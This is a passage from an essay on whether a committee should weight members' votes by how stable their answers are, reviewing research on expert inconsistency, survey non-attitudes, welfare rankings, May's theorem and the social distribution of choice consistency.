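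To use stability as a sign of reliability, the committee would have to know how often steady members' usual answers had been right on similar questions. Suppose they had been right 80% of the time, and wavering members' usual answers 65% of the time, with independent errors. Each steady member's usual answer would then have a weight of 1.39 and each wavering member's a weight of 0.62, so B, with two steady members, would beat A, with three wavering members, by 2.77 to 1.86. If steady members had been right only 70% of the time, A would win by 1.86 to 1.69. Treating 95% stability as 95% accuracy would give each steady member a weight of 2.94, which is far too high in either case.

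### Doctors who read the same images twice

Medical diagnosis can test this because later examinations can show which answers were right. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) reanalysed data from two groups of experts who had judged the same images twice. In one group, 102 radiologists read mammograms three to nine months apart, and the median radiologist changed 21% of the diagnoses. In the other, 13 chiropractors and radiologists read 300 X-rays of the lower spine three months apart and typically changed 13% of the diagnoses.

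Experts were more likely to repeat a diagnosis when other experts agreed with it, even though they did not know what the others had said. This was true whether or not the majority was right. The researchers call a case "kind" if most experts judge it correctly and "wicked" if most judge it incorrectly. On a wicked case, a consistent expert usually repeats the wrong diagnosis. The evidence for this was clearer for the mammograms than for the spine X-rays, which included few wicked cases. All the repeated mammograms came from women without cancer, so the errors on them were false alarms.

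Litvinova and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. An expert samples an odd number of cues, such as the shape or texture of a mass, from an image and follows the majority. Suppose 70% of the cues in a case point to the correct diagnosis. An expert who samples three cues is right 78% of the time and gives different answers on two readings 34% of the time. An expert who samples nine is right 90% of the time and gives different answers 18% of the time. The more stable expert is therefore also more accurate.

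If only 30% of the cues point to the correct diagnosis, the expert who uses more information is still more stable, but she is now less accurate. She is right 10% of the time, compared with 22% for the other expert. Stability is therefore a sign of accuracy only where most cases are kind. Most cases probably are kind in most fields, since experts who were usually wrong would do worse than a coin toss.

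Litvinova and colleagues also found that the inconsistency of experts' judgements varied more from case to case than from expert to expert. An expert could therefore look unreliable because she had received harder cases, so a fair comparison requires all the experts to judge the same ones.

A group could use confidence instead of stability to avoid repeating questions, but confidence has a similar weakness. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people's answers to a perceptual task without letting them talk, and always took the more confident person's answer. This usually did better than the better individual, but it made the results worse when most people were wrong. Koriat argues that confidence reflects how widely people share an answer, whether or not it is correct.

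### Discrimination divided by inconsistency

Weiss and Shanteau proposed a measure that doesn't reward people for giving the same answer to everything. In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), they argue that an expert must respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index combines the two requirements:

index = discrimination / inconsistency

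For numerical judgements, discrimination is the variance of a person's average ratings for different cases, multiplied by the number of times she rated each case. Inconsistency is the variance of her repeated ratings of the same case, averaged across cases. Suppose four committee members each rate the flood risk of three sites twice, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Member | Site A | Site B | Site C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
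|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 3 | 5, 5 | 8, 7 | 12.5 | 0.33 | 37.5 |
| Ben | 1, 5 | 7, 3 | 6, 8 | 8 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Clara | 5, 5 | 5, 6 | 5, 5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Dan | 8, 7 | 5, 5 | 2, 3 | 12.5 | 0.33 | 37.5 |

Clara is the most consistent, but she scores lowest because she hardly distinguishes between the sites. Ana and Dan have the same high score even though they rank the sites in opposite orders, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. Dan may be consistently judging something irrelevant, such as how far each site is from his house. Weiss and Shanteau accept that a high score is necessary for expertise but not sufficient.

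Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested the index on tasks with known answers. They showed 20 students pairs of numbers for a few seconds and asked them to add or multiply the numbers in their heads. The students answered each problem twice. The researchers ranked the students by the index and by their average distance from the correct answers. The rank correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

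In a second experiment, 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target from nine starting points at three distances. The researchers calculated the index from how far the ball travelled, without using the target's position, and it correlated with accuracy at 0.68. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few participants, with approximate 95% intervals of 0.02 to 0.75 for the students and 0.17 to 0.90 for the golfers.

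Weiss and colleagues also describe earlier studies of simulated air traffic control. Controllers' scores fell when they had more planes to manage and rose with training, even after the number of accidents had stopped falling. The index can therefore detect some differences in skill that cruder measures miss.

The index has not always distinguished experts from novices. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in scenarios about flying in bad weather. The three groups' index scores did not differ significantly and had no relationship with flight experience. This is a weaker test than one with correct answers, because experienced pilots are not necessarily better judges of weather. The result still gives a committee reason to check the index in its own field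 before using it to set anyone's influence.

### Agreement with other judges

If most judges are right more often than wrong, a judge who often agrees with the others is probably accurate. Suppose a colleague is right 70% of the time and everyone's errors are independent. A person who is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9) agrees with the colleague when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. A person with q = 0.6 agrees with the colleague only 54% of the time. If the colleague were right only 30% of the time, the better judge would agree with the colleague less often than the worse one.

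Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) proved in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* that the same holds for a person's average agreement with everyone else, as long as the others' average accuracy is above one half. They then compared each person's average agreement with their accuracy in four datasets.

| Task | Judges | Cases | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
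| Detecting breast cancer | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Detecting skin cancer | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting political events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

In all four sets, people who agreed most with others on one group of cases were also more accurate than average on other cases. About 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify the better judges. In simulations, the method usually still worked, though less well, when the judges' decisions were related.

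Agreement also predicted accuracy better than the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index when Weiss and colleagues applied both to the same people. They measured agreement as how close each person's answers were to the group's average. This measure's correlation with accuracy was 0.70 for arithmetic and 0.89 for golf, compared with 0.46 and 0.68 for the index. A group would therefore do better to look at agreement than at consistency when judges face the same cases and most are competent.

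Like stability, agreement with others does not show whose judgement is more reliable in "wicked" cases, where most people are wrong. Kurvers and colleagues found that their method did not identify the people who were right in these cases. They mention another method for such cases, by Prelec and colleagues, which selects answers that are more popular than people predicted.

When people differ only in taste, agreement shows only who shares the majority's preferences. If three committee members prefer short journeys and two prefer attractive buildings, each of the three will tend to agree with more of the committee than either of the two. Giving more weight to members who agree with others would therefore increase the majority's influence without making any decision more accurate.

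### Reducing sampling error

A statistician could defend stability weights even where there is no correct answer. Suppose a committee wants to estimate the average of its members' choice probabilities but has only a few answers from each. The estimates for wavering members will have larger random errors, so giving those members less weight would make the average less sensitive to chance.

The usual method for combining measurements is inverse-variance weighting, which weights each measurement by 1 divided by its variance. It works well when the measurements are all of the same quantity. If two surveyors measure the height of the same riverbank, and one typically makes errors three times as large as the other's, the more precise surveyor should get nine times the weight.

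Two people's choice probabilities are different quantities. Suppose one member picks A with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.9, so their mean is 0.70. After n answers each, the variances of the estimates are 0.5 × 0.5/n = 0.25/n and 0.9 × 0.1/n = 0.09/n. Inverse-variance weighting therefore gives the steadier member 2.78 times the weight of the other:

(0.5 + 2.78 × 0.9) / 3.78 = 0.79

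This figure leans towards the steadier member's preference, so it no longer estimates the group's mean. More answers would make it more precise but no closer to 0.70.

The committee can reduce the random error by asking the wavering member more often, without changing anyone's influence. If she answers 28 times and the steadier member answers ten times, the estimates for the two members will be about equally precise.

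| Method | Expected result | Random error (standard error) | Typical distance from 0.70 (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, ten answers each | 0.70 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Inverse-variance weights, ten answers each | 0.79 | 0.081 | 0.124 |
| Equal weights, 28 and ten answers | 0.70 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

With ten answers each, inverse-variance weighting reduces the random error slightly but increases the total error. These figures also assume that we know the true variances, but in practice we would have to estimate them from the same answers. The steadier member has about a one in three chance of picking A all ten times, which would make her estimated variance zero and her weight infinite.

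Extra questions can also help when there is a correct answer, but they correct only some kinds of error. If a member picks the drier site 60% of the time, and her answers are independent, her most frequent choice in 25 answers will be correct 85% of the time. If she picks it only 40% of the time, more questions will make her most frequent choice more likely to be wrong. Litvinova and colleagues suggest asking experts to look again at cases they feel unsure about, and using the more confident answer if the two conflict. In both of their datasets, this was more accurate than choosing between the conflicting answers at random.

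### Pairs who weight each other too equally

People often give one another equal weight even when they know that one of them is a better judge. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues studied this in Denmark, Iran and China in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (2015). According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), 98 men worked in pairs on 256 trials of a visual task. Each man decided privately which of two displays contained a faint target and said how confident he was. When the partners disagreed, the researchers picked one of them at random to make the joint decision.

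The better member of a pair was right in about 70% of disagreements but followed the weaker member more than 40% of the time. The weaker member followed the better one only about half the time. The pattern continued when the researchers showed the partners how well each was doing, secretly made the task harder for the weaker member, or paid for correct decisions.

The article treats following the weaker partner in 30% of disagreements as the logical choice. That would be ideal only if the better partner could tell which 30% to concede, perhaps from how confident each of them was. Otherwise, he should never concede. He would be right in 70% of disagreements if he always kept his own answer, 58% if he conceded 30% of them at random, and 54% if he conceded 40% at random.

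The researchers suggest that people may want to share responsibility for mistakes, and that better judges may not want to exclude their partners. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of such research, adds that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence. This makes it harder to tell from the discussion who is the better judge.

Earlier experiments by Bahrami and colleagues show when equal treatment reduces accuracy. Pairs who discussed their disagreements were more accurate than their better member only if both had similar sensitivity to the target. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* reports that the weaker member needs at least 40% of the stronger member's sensitivity for the pair to have this advantage.

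*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* suggests that partners communicate a single ratio, the strength of what they saw divided by the noise in their perception. A listener can't recover the strength or the noise from the ratio alone, just as we can't separate a utility gap from the noise scale using choices alone.

These experiments support giving more weight to people who have proved more accurate, which is different from being more stable. The library committee could test its members on sites with a known history of flooding, but it would need many questions to set the weights precisely. A member who answered 20 out of 25 correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy from 0.61 to 0.91, and therefore an optimal weight from 0.44 to 2.33.

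## Does an unstable answer express a real preference?

According to the argument from genuineness, members who give unstable answers should get less weight because only real preferences should influence a group's decision. If a member of the library committee has no preference between the sites, counting her vote in full lets chance affect the result.

The argument assumes that people whose answers vary usually lack a preference. But a member who prefers A may vary her answers because the question is unclear or she sometimes makes mistakes. In that case, the committee doesn't need to reduce her influence, since it can ask her several times and count her most common answer. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether voters who change their answers lack a preference or have one that their answers don't reliably reflect.

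### Guesses or vague questions?

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, researchers asked the same Americans the same questions about political issues. Philip Converse found that on a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute, Smith (1981) recounts why Converse doubted that people had changed their minds. The overall split of opinion barely moved, so changes in one direction would have had to cancel out changes in the other almost exactly. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart, but they would have agreed less if people had been gradually changing their minds.

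Converse proposed that the public consists of two groups. One has real opinions that never change. The other has no opinion, which he called a non-attitude, and answers at random to oblige the interviewer or hide its ignorance. This model fitted the answers to a question about the government's role in housing and electric power almost perfectly. It fitted the other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

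Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, explained the same interviews differently. In his model, people have real opinions, but the questions and answer categories are vague, so each answer is the person's opinion plus a random error.

Suppose 1,000 people choose between A and B in three waves of interviews, and opinion is evenly divided. In a simple version of Converse's model, 300 people always give the same answer and 700 toss a coin each time. In a simple version of Achen's, everyone leans toward A or B and has a 77% chance of giving that answer each time.

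| Answers over three waves | Converse: 300 firm, 700 guessing | Achen: everyone 77% stable |
|---|---|---|
| AAA or BBB | 300 + 175 = 475 | 475 |
| AAB or BBA | 175 | 175 |
| ABB or BAA | 175 | 175 |
| ABA or BAB | 175 | 175 |

Under both models, 650 people give the same answer in any two waves, which matches Converse's 13 in 20. The models also predict the same number of people for every pattern of answers over three waves, so three waves of this question could not show which model is right. More waves would, because after ten, about 301 people would have given the same answer every time under Converse's model, but only 77 under Achen's.

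Stability weights would affect these two populations very differently. If we knew everyone's true stability and weighted their votes by the stability margin, only the 300 people with opinions would count in the first population, as they should according to the argument from genuineness. In the second, everyone would have the same weight, so the weights would change nothing.

The questions in the real interviews offered more than two answers, so researchers usually analyse the correlations between waves. These were typically between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 between any two of the three waves. In a simple model of measurement error, we first estimate the reliability of the question, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences of opinion:

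reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃ = 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.4

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second waves, and so on. Dividing the observed correlation by the reliability gives a correlation of 1 between people's true opinions in different waves. So 60% of the variation in answers is error, and nobody's opinion has changed. If the correlation between the first and third waves had been only 0.2, the reliability would have been 0.8 and the true correlation between successive waves 0.5. That would mean many people had changed their minds.

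With a related method, Achen concluded that vague questions caused nearly all the inconsistency. He also found that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions. This is evidence against the idea that many people were guessing, but he had only three answers from each person.

Correcting for error does not by itself rule out guessing. If 40% of people never changed their answer and 60% tossed a coin, all three correlations would again be 0.4, and the method's estimate would again be that true opinions were perfectly stable. The method treats each guess as an error in reporting an opinion, even though the guessers have no opinion to report.

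In *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, Pierce and Rose (1974) also rejected the claim that only 20–30% of Americans had true attitudes, because answers can vary around a stable attitude. Smith replies that this kind of variation surely exists, but we have little reason to think it explains all the instability in people's answers. He suspects there is a continuum between having an attitude and having none. For example, someone who has never thought about an issue may understand the question and form a sincere opinion on the spot.

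Other evidence suggests that at least some people guess. In a 1956 survey that Smith describes, between 62% and 83% of the people who did not know a basic fact about an issue still gave an opinion on it. In a Gallup poll, 96% had an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, but a quarter did not know whether the budget was balanced. These people may still have had real opinions, since someone can want a balanced budget without knowing whether the current one is balanced.

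### Reasons on both sides

Converse and Achen both assumed that a person with an opinion on an issue has only one. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people have reasons, which they call considerations, for favouring either side of most issues. People answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind, which are more likely to be ones they have thought about recently.

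Suppose a committee member has six reasons for preferring site A and four for preferring site B, all equally important to her. If she thinks of one at random, she picks A 60% of the time. If she thinks of three and follows the majority, she picks A 67% of the time, and with five she picks it 74% of the time. If she thinks of nine, she always picks A. Her reasons are the same in every case, and only the number she recalls differs.

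Zaller and Feldman describe a teacher who strongly favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and did not mention schools. Both answers seem sincere, but each reflects only part of what the teacher cares about.

To measure such ambivalence, the researchers used a survey of 457 people, 360 of whom were interviewed again a month later. It covered job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans. Some people answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. About a third to a half of them showed signs of ambivalence, depending on the issue. Others said what the question brought to mind before they answered, and about three quarters of them were ambivalent.

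People's remarks after answering correlated with their answers at about 0.70 within the same interview. Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the thoughts caused the answers, and some people may have made up reasons to justify their answers. The remarks still show that many people could see reasons to support each side.

Zaller and Feldman conclude that most survey answers do not reveal a "true attitude". A committee could also treat the balance of all a member's reasons as her preference. The member with six reasons for A and four for B would then prefer A, even though she answers B fairly often.

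### Later evidence

If single answers contain a lot of error, averaging many of them should reduce it. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged each person's answers to many questions about the same broad issue and found that the averages were much more stable over time than the single answers. This supports Achen's view that people have stable leanings on broad issues.

A stable average across many questions doesn't show that nearly everyone has an underlying leaning. Suppose 30% of people have firm views that they express in every answer, and 70% toss a coin each time. The correlation between two survey waves is 0.30 for a single question but 0.81 for the average of ten, because the guessers' averages fall near the middle while the others' stay far apart. A stable average can also hide indecision about a particular question. A committee member may consistently care about convenience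 but have no settled preference between two sites that are convenient in different ways.

Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) found that voters gave more stable answers when they knew which political positions usually go together and agreed with their own party. If vague questions caused most of the instability, we would expect well-informed and poorly informed people to be about equally unstable, so some of the instability seems to lie in people's opinions. The finding also suggests that people can give stable answers without having thought an issue through, since a voter who knows the party's position can repeat it.

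Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both of the older explanations. In most of their surveys, people chose between two fictional election candidates, answered some other questions, and then saw the first pair again. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer within minutes. None of the 9,472 people in an earlier study with this design mentioned noticing a repeated question.

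Jenke and King compared four questions from a national election study with clearer versions and found no significant difference in instability. They also put the same leading question before both showings of a pair, so that the same considerations would come to mind each time. This barely affected how often people changed their answers, although other influences on what people thought of could still have varied.

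The form of a question can also affect how stable its answers are. Jenke and King found that 53% of people changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation that used a seven-point scale, while hardly anyone changed their answer about their gender. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, studied 96 questions and found that those with more answer options tended to be more reliable. The two results are compatible because moving from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale counts as a changed answer but hardly lowers the correlation between repeated answers.

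In eight further experiments, Jenke and King told people which candidate was probably better. In one, people chose between candidates A and B for each of four offices, and A had a three in four chance of being better. Voting for A every time gave the best chance of a good result, but 45% mixed their votes. Across the eight experiments, about half did. Jenke and King conclude that people have clear preferences on many issues, but that their choices contain some randomness that no questionnaire can remove.

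The experiments show that people can vary their choices even when they know which option is probably better. They are weaker evidence that this variation is unavoidable, because people who fill four offices at once may spread their votes on purpose, as many of Agranov and Ortoleva's students did with gambles. The 23% figure doesn't rule out non-attitudes, because we would expect it if everyone had a response stability of 87%, but also if 54% of people never changed their answer and 46% tossed a coin.

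An unstable answer is weak evidence that a particular person has no preference. Some people probably guess, but the surveys don't give a reliable estimate of how many.

### Ranking the options when choices conflict

Economists face a similar problem when they try to judge what is better for a person whose choices conflict. Several have proposed ways to rank the options from such choices without first deciding whether the person has a true preference.

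Bernheim and Rangel (2009) keep only the rankings that a person's choices never contradict. Roughly, A is better for her than B if she never picks B when she could have had A. Their method therefore gives no ranking for a member who picks A 60% of the time. A member who nearly always picks B also has no ranking once she has picked A a single time. If the committee asked 50 times, the chance of this happening would be 92% for a member who picks B 95% of the time and 39% for one who picks B 99% of the time. The more often the committee asks, the fewer members have a ranking.

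Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) choose the ranking that needs the fewest swaps to agree with a person's choices. The number of swaps for each choice is the number of available options that the ranking places above the one she picked. If the ranking is A, B, C and she picks C from all three, that makes two swaps. For the member who picks A over B 60% of the time, placing A first requires 40 swaps per 100 choices and placing B first requires 60, so A comes first.

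Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, start from a condition they call Combination. If a member's weekday choices and her weekend choices each support ranking A at least as high as B, then her choices on all days together should too. With some further conditions, they prove that options must be ranked by a score, which is a weighted sum of how often she picks the option in each situation. If the only question is A or B, always asked in the same way, the option she picks more often ranks higher.

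The weights matter when she answers more than one question. Suppose she picks A over B 60% of the time, but when site C is also available, she picks A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%. Adding the shares with equal weights gives A and B 0.9 each. A ranks higher if the two-site question gets more weight, and B ranks higher if the three-site question does. Chambers and Hayashi say that the economist must supply a prior view of how much each situation matters. Their method also ignores the order of the choices, so it cannot distinguish a member who has learned to prefer B from one who keeps wavering.

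| Method | Member who picks A 60% of the time | Member who picks B 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | No ranking | No ranking, once she has picked A |
| Apesteguia and Ballester | A over B, with 40 swaps per 100 choices | B over A, with 5 swaps per 100 choices |
| Chambers and Hayashi | A over B | B over A |

If the committee used the rankings from either of the last two methods and gave each member one vote, A would win by three votes to two. Bernheim and Rangel's method would probably leave all five members' rankings unresolved after enough questions, so the committee would have no basis for choosing either site. None of these methods gradually reduces a person's influence as her choices become less stable. Someone could use the number of swaps to set voting weights, but would need a separate argument that people whose choices fit a ranking less closely should have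 less say.

Chambers and Hayashi also point out that choices alone cannot distinguish a person who makes mistakes from one who has no consistent preference. The argument from genuineness depends on that distinction. In a later draft, they describe the ranking they assign to a person as a suitable proxy for that person's welfare, and doubt that we know what a "true" preference would look like.

### Careful waverers and careless stalwarts

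People can waver because they take an issue seriously. Zaller and Feldman quote Hochschild's (1981) account of Vincent Sartori, who could not decide whether the government should guarantee everyone an income. He thought most rich people did not deserve their wealth, but he was angry about people who claimed welfare and refused to work. He cared about both equality and work, and these values favored different answers. A group that gave him little weight because he wavered would treat him like someone who had never thought about poverty.

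Other people are consistent because they have considered only one side. A committee member who knows one reason for site A and none for B will pick A every time. If she reads a report on B and finds some good reasons for it, her choices may become less stable, even though she now understands the decision better. A member who refuses to read the report stays perfectly consistent. Achen mentions Bennett's (1974) argument that uninformed citizens may develop stable opinions precisely because their lack of information leaves them open to symbolic appeals by political leaders.

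These cases probably aren't typical. Smith lists political interest and information among the traits that researchers in Converse's tradition associate with consistent answers. Zaller and Feldman found that people who knew more about politics mentioned more considerations. Someone who can recall many reasons at once should answer more steadily than someone who thinks of one at a time. Learning about an issue can therefore make people's answers less stable, by giving them reasons on the other side, or more stable, by helping them weigh everything together. Even if informed people's answers are more stable on average, weighting by stability could give a particular member far too much or too little influence.

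A defender of stability weights can reply that unstable answers are easy to manipulate. In an experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, the figure rose to 73%. If question order can change so many answers, whoever writes the questions gains influence over the result.

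This is a good reason to design questions carefully, but stable answers can be just as biased. If the same leading question always comes first, it can push people towards the same answer each time. Jenke and King's leading questions shifted people's choices but barely changed how often they gave different answers. A committee that always heard the case for site A first might get steady answers from its members and never notice that the order had influenced them.

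### Abstaining, staying undecided and thinking again

A group that doesn't want to count guesses can let members say that they have no view. People often choose that answer when it is offered but seldom volunteer it, perhaps because they don't want to seem ignorant, so the ballot should include it. Smith reports an experiment in the 1978 General Social Survey, which asked Americans to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the interviewer offered "don't know" as an answer, 22.4% chose it, compared with 4.7% when the interviewer didn't mention it.

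If the three members who pick site A 60% of the time abstained, B would win by two votes to none. Requiring a minimum stability of 80% would produce the same result, but with abstention the three members would choose not to vote. A member who wavers because she has good reasons for both sites could still vote, while one who doesn't mind which site wins could leave the decision to others. Abstention works less well for people who don't realise how little they know, and a conscientious member may abstain when a careless one wouldn't.

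Recording "undecided" as an answer would show the group that two members voted for B and three had not made up their minds, which a result of 2–0 hides. The committee could also require a majority of all its members, so that B would need three votes and the two steady members could not decide for everyone. But if neither site ever got three votes, the town would have no new library, which some members might prefer.

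If the decision can wait, the undecided members can think further, though this may make them feel less certain at first. Zaller and Feldman's interviewers questioned some people after they had answered and had others think aloud beforehand. Between 26% and 42% of the first group gave conflicting reasons on an issue, compared with 63–71% of the second. The second group also had to answer more questions about their thoughts, which probably explains part of the difference. By weighing these reasons, members may still reach a steadier judgement than they could from whatever came to mind first.

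In an ordinary ballot of the library committee, A now wins 26% of the time. Suppose the three members who lean towards A visit both sites and discuss them. If this confirms their leaning and raises their probability of choosing A to 0.95, A will win 87% of the time. If they discover that they prefer B and the probability falls to 0.05, B will almost always win. Under a rule that discounted these three members today, the committee could choose B without finding out which would happen.

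Some members may still waver after the discussion. A member who finds the sites equally good loses nothing by abstaining. One who still sees serious reasons on both sides can vote for the site that seems slightly better to her. Discussion can also make people's preferences stable for poor reasons, for example if they adopt the most confident speaker's view. The committee could ask everyone again in private a week later, which would show whether their new preferences had lasted but not whether good reasons had produced them.

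## Would stability weights be fair, and could people manipulate them?

If the library committee gave its two steady members more weight, those two could outvote the three who lean towards site A. The three could object that the committee no longer treated its members as equals. They could also start answering A every time, which would make them look as steady as the other two.

### May's theorem

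In 1952, Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them as follows:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if members swap votes with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every member switches to the other option, the result switches too.
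- Positive responsiveness: if some members switch to A and nobody else changes, the result never moves towards B, and a tie becomes a win for A.

We can see why with a committee of five. Suppose a rule did not choose A when three members voted for A and two for B. By neutrality and anonymity, it would not choose B when three voted for B and two for A, so the result in that case would be A or a tie. If one of the B voters then switched to A, there would be three votes for A and two for B, and positive responsiveness would make A win. By anonymity, it doesn't matter whose votes they are, so the rule would have to choose A whenever the vote was three to two for A, which contradicts the assumption.

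A weighted majority rule with unequal weights violates anonymity. Suppose the committee gives two named members two votes each and the other three one each. If the two favour B and the other three favour A, B wins by 4 votes to 3. If one of the two swaps opinions with one of the three, A wins by 4 to 3, although three of the five people favoured A both times.

Stability weights less clearly violate anonymity, because they depend on how members answer rather than who they are. Averaging members' choice probabilities satisfies anonymity, since the average stays the same if two members swap probabilities. Averaging also meets the other conditions of May's theorem if we restate them for probabilities. The theorem doesn't rule out averaging, because it covers only rules that take one vote from each member.

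Taking a majority of members' modal options violates positive responsiveness, one of the restated conditions. Suppose a committee of two has one member who picks A 60% of the time and one who picks B 60% of the time, so the modal options tie. If the first member's probability of picking A rises to 70%, positive responsiveness requires A to win, but the modal options still tie. We therefore can't use May's conditions to judge which rule is fairer until we decide whether each member should contribute a vote or a probability.

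### What "one person, one vote" requires

Suppose two members both favour site A, but one picks it 60% of the time and the other 95%. Averaging gives the first member a weight of 0.20 and the second a weight of 0.90. The first could complain that her preference for A counts less than a quarter as much as her colleague's. If "one person, one vote" means everyone's preferred option should count equally, averaging violates it.

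A defender can reply that an ordinary ballot also favours steady members. Averaging gives both members exactly the influence they could expect in a ballot, and we don't usually think ballots are unfair to people who waver.

However, a ballot lets the wavering member decide on the day how to use her full vote, whereas averaging splits her vote according to her earlier answers, even if she made up her mind that morning.

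Another reply is that treating people equally may require considering how much each of them cares. In their draft, Argenziano and Gilboa describe counting noticeable steps as "one person one vote" adjusted for people's needs. We expect a healthy young passenger to give up a seat on a crowded bus to a pregnant woman, and airlines let families with small children board first. These practices imply that the seat or the shorter wait matters more to some people, not that the other passengers count for less. Argenziano and Gilboa also mention a form of anonymity that fits this view. If a change would improve one person's situation by exactly one noticeable step, society should not care who that person is.

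This is a good argument that equal concern can justify unequal influence. But it supports stability weights only if stability shows how much people care, and stability often doesn't show this. We can usually see who needs a seat on the bus, and we wouldn't judge that need by how consistently each passenger said they wanted to sit down.

Equal votes also spare members from having to prove to their colleagues that their wishes matter, a benefit the bus example leaves out. Once influence depends on how much people care, someone has to measure how strongly each person cares, and whoever does so gains power over the others.

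### Who would gain influence?

A rule that ignores who people are can still favour some social groups. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) asked 1,182 Dutch adults to make 25 choices each. In each choice, people divided points between two accounts, knowing that a computer would pick one account at random and that the points in it could earn them money. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one choice to the next. The researchers then measured how closely each person's choices fit a single ranking of the options.

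Suppose a woman can have up to 100 points in account X, up to 50 in account Y, or a mixture, and she takes 20 in X and 40 in Y. In another choice, the limits are reversed, and she takes 40 in X and 20 in Y. Both times, she could have had the other mixture for 80% of her budget. If she prefers more points to fewer, no ranking can explain both choices. Cutting both budgets by 20% would remove the contradiction, so her consistency score for these two choices is 0.80.

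The average score was 0.88. The researchers found lower average scores in some groups than in others:

| Group with the lower score | Compared with | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | Younger people | 5.1 |
| People with low incomes | People with high incomes | 3.3 |
| People with less education | People with more education | 2.6 |
| Women | Men | 2.4 |

Households also had 15–19% more wealth on average when the person who managed their finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, even after the researchers accounted for income and education. These estimates imply a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so the differences between groups are only about a fifth to two fifths of a standard deviation. Many people in the lower-scoring groups are more consistent than the average person in the higher-scoring ones.

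The score measures whether a person's different choices are consistent with each other, not whether the person repeats the same choice. The woman in the example, like the stamp collector with cyclic preferences, could make the same inconsistent choices every time and still be perfectly stable. The study therefore doesn't show that poorer, older or less educated people would have lower stability weights.

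Studies that estimate the noise in people's choices come closer to answering that question. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Tyran and colleagues (2013) recruited a large sample from the general Danish population. Participants chose between a safer and a riskier gamble in lists where the riskier one became more attractive further down. Someone who made no errors would start with the safer gamble and switch once. The researchers estimated that people with higher cognitive ability chose with less noise.

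They also found that noise can look like a preference. Someone who would ideally switch near the top of the list has more chances to pick the safer gamble by mistake, so errors make her look too cautious, while errors make someone who would switch near the bottom look too bold. People with lower cognitive ability therefore seemed more cautious on one list and less cautious on another. When the researchers let the amount of noise differ between people, they found no link between cognitive ability and attitudes to risk. In *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018) again linked cognitive ability to noise and not to risk preferences.

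*Heterogeneity in Risky Choice Behavior in a Broad Population* (von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström, 2011) found that among 1,422 Dutch people, the tendency to choose at random was associated with social and economic circumstances.

In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 sets of gambles five times each and counted how many of each person's choices would have to change to fit one ranking. People with higher scores on a cognitive test needed fewer changes, but the correlation was weak (0.12 in absolute value), and the researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. The count doesn't measure how often people repeated a choice, because the researchers treated choosing different gambles from the same set on different occasions as possible indifference, which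 a consistent ranking allows.

The share of participants whose choices fitted a ranking without ties rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the last. People whose choices became consistent had higher cognitive ability than those whose choices did not. Giving everyone practice before measuring their stability might therefore not remove the differences between people.

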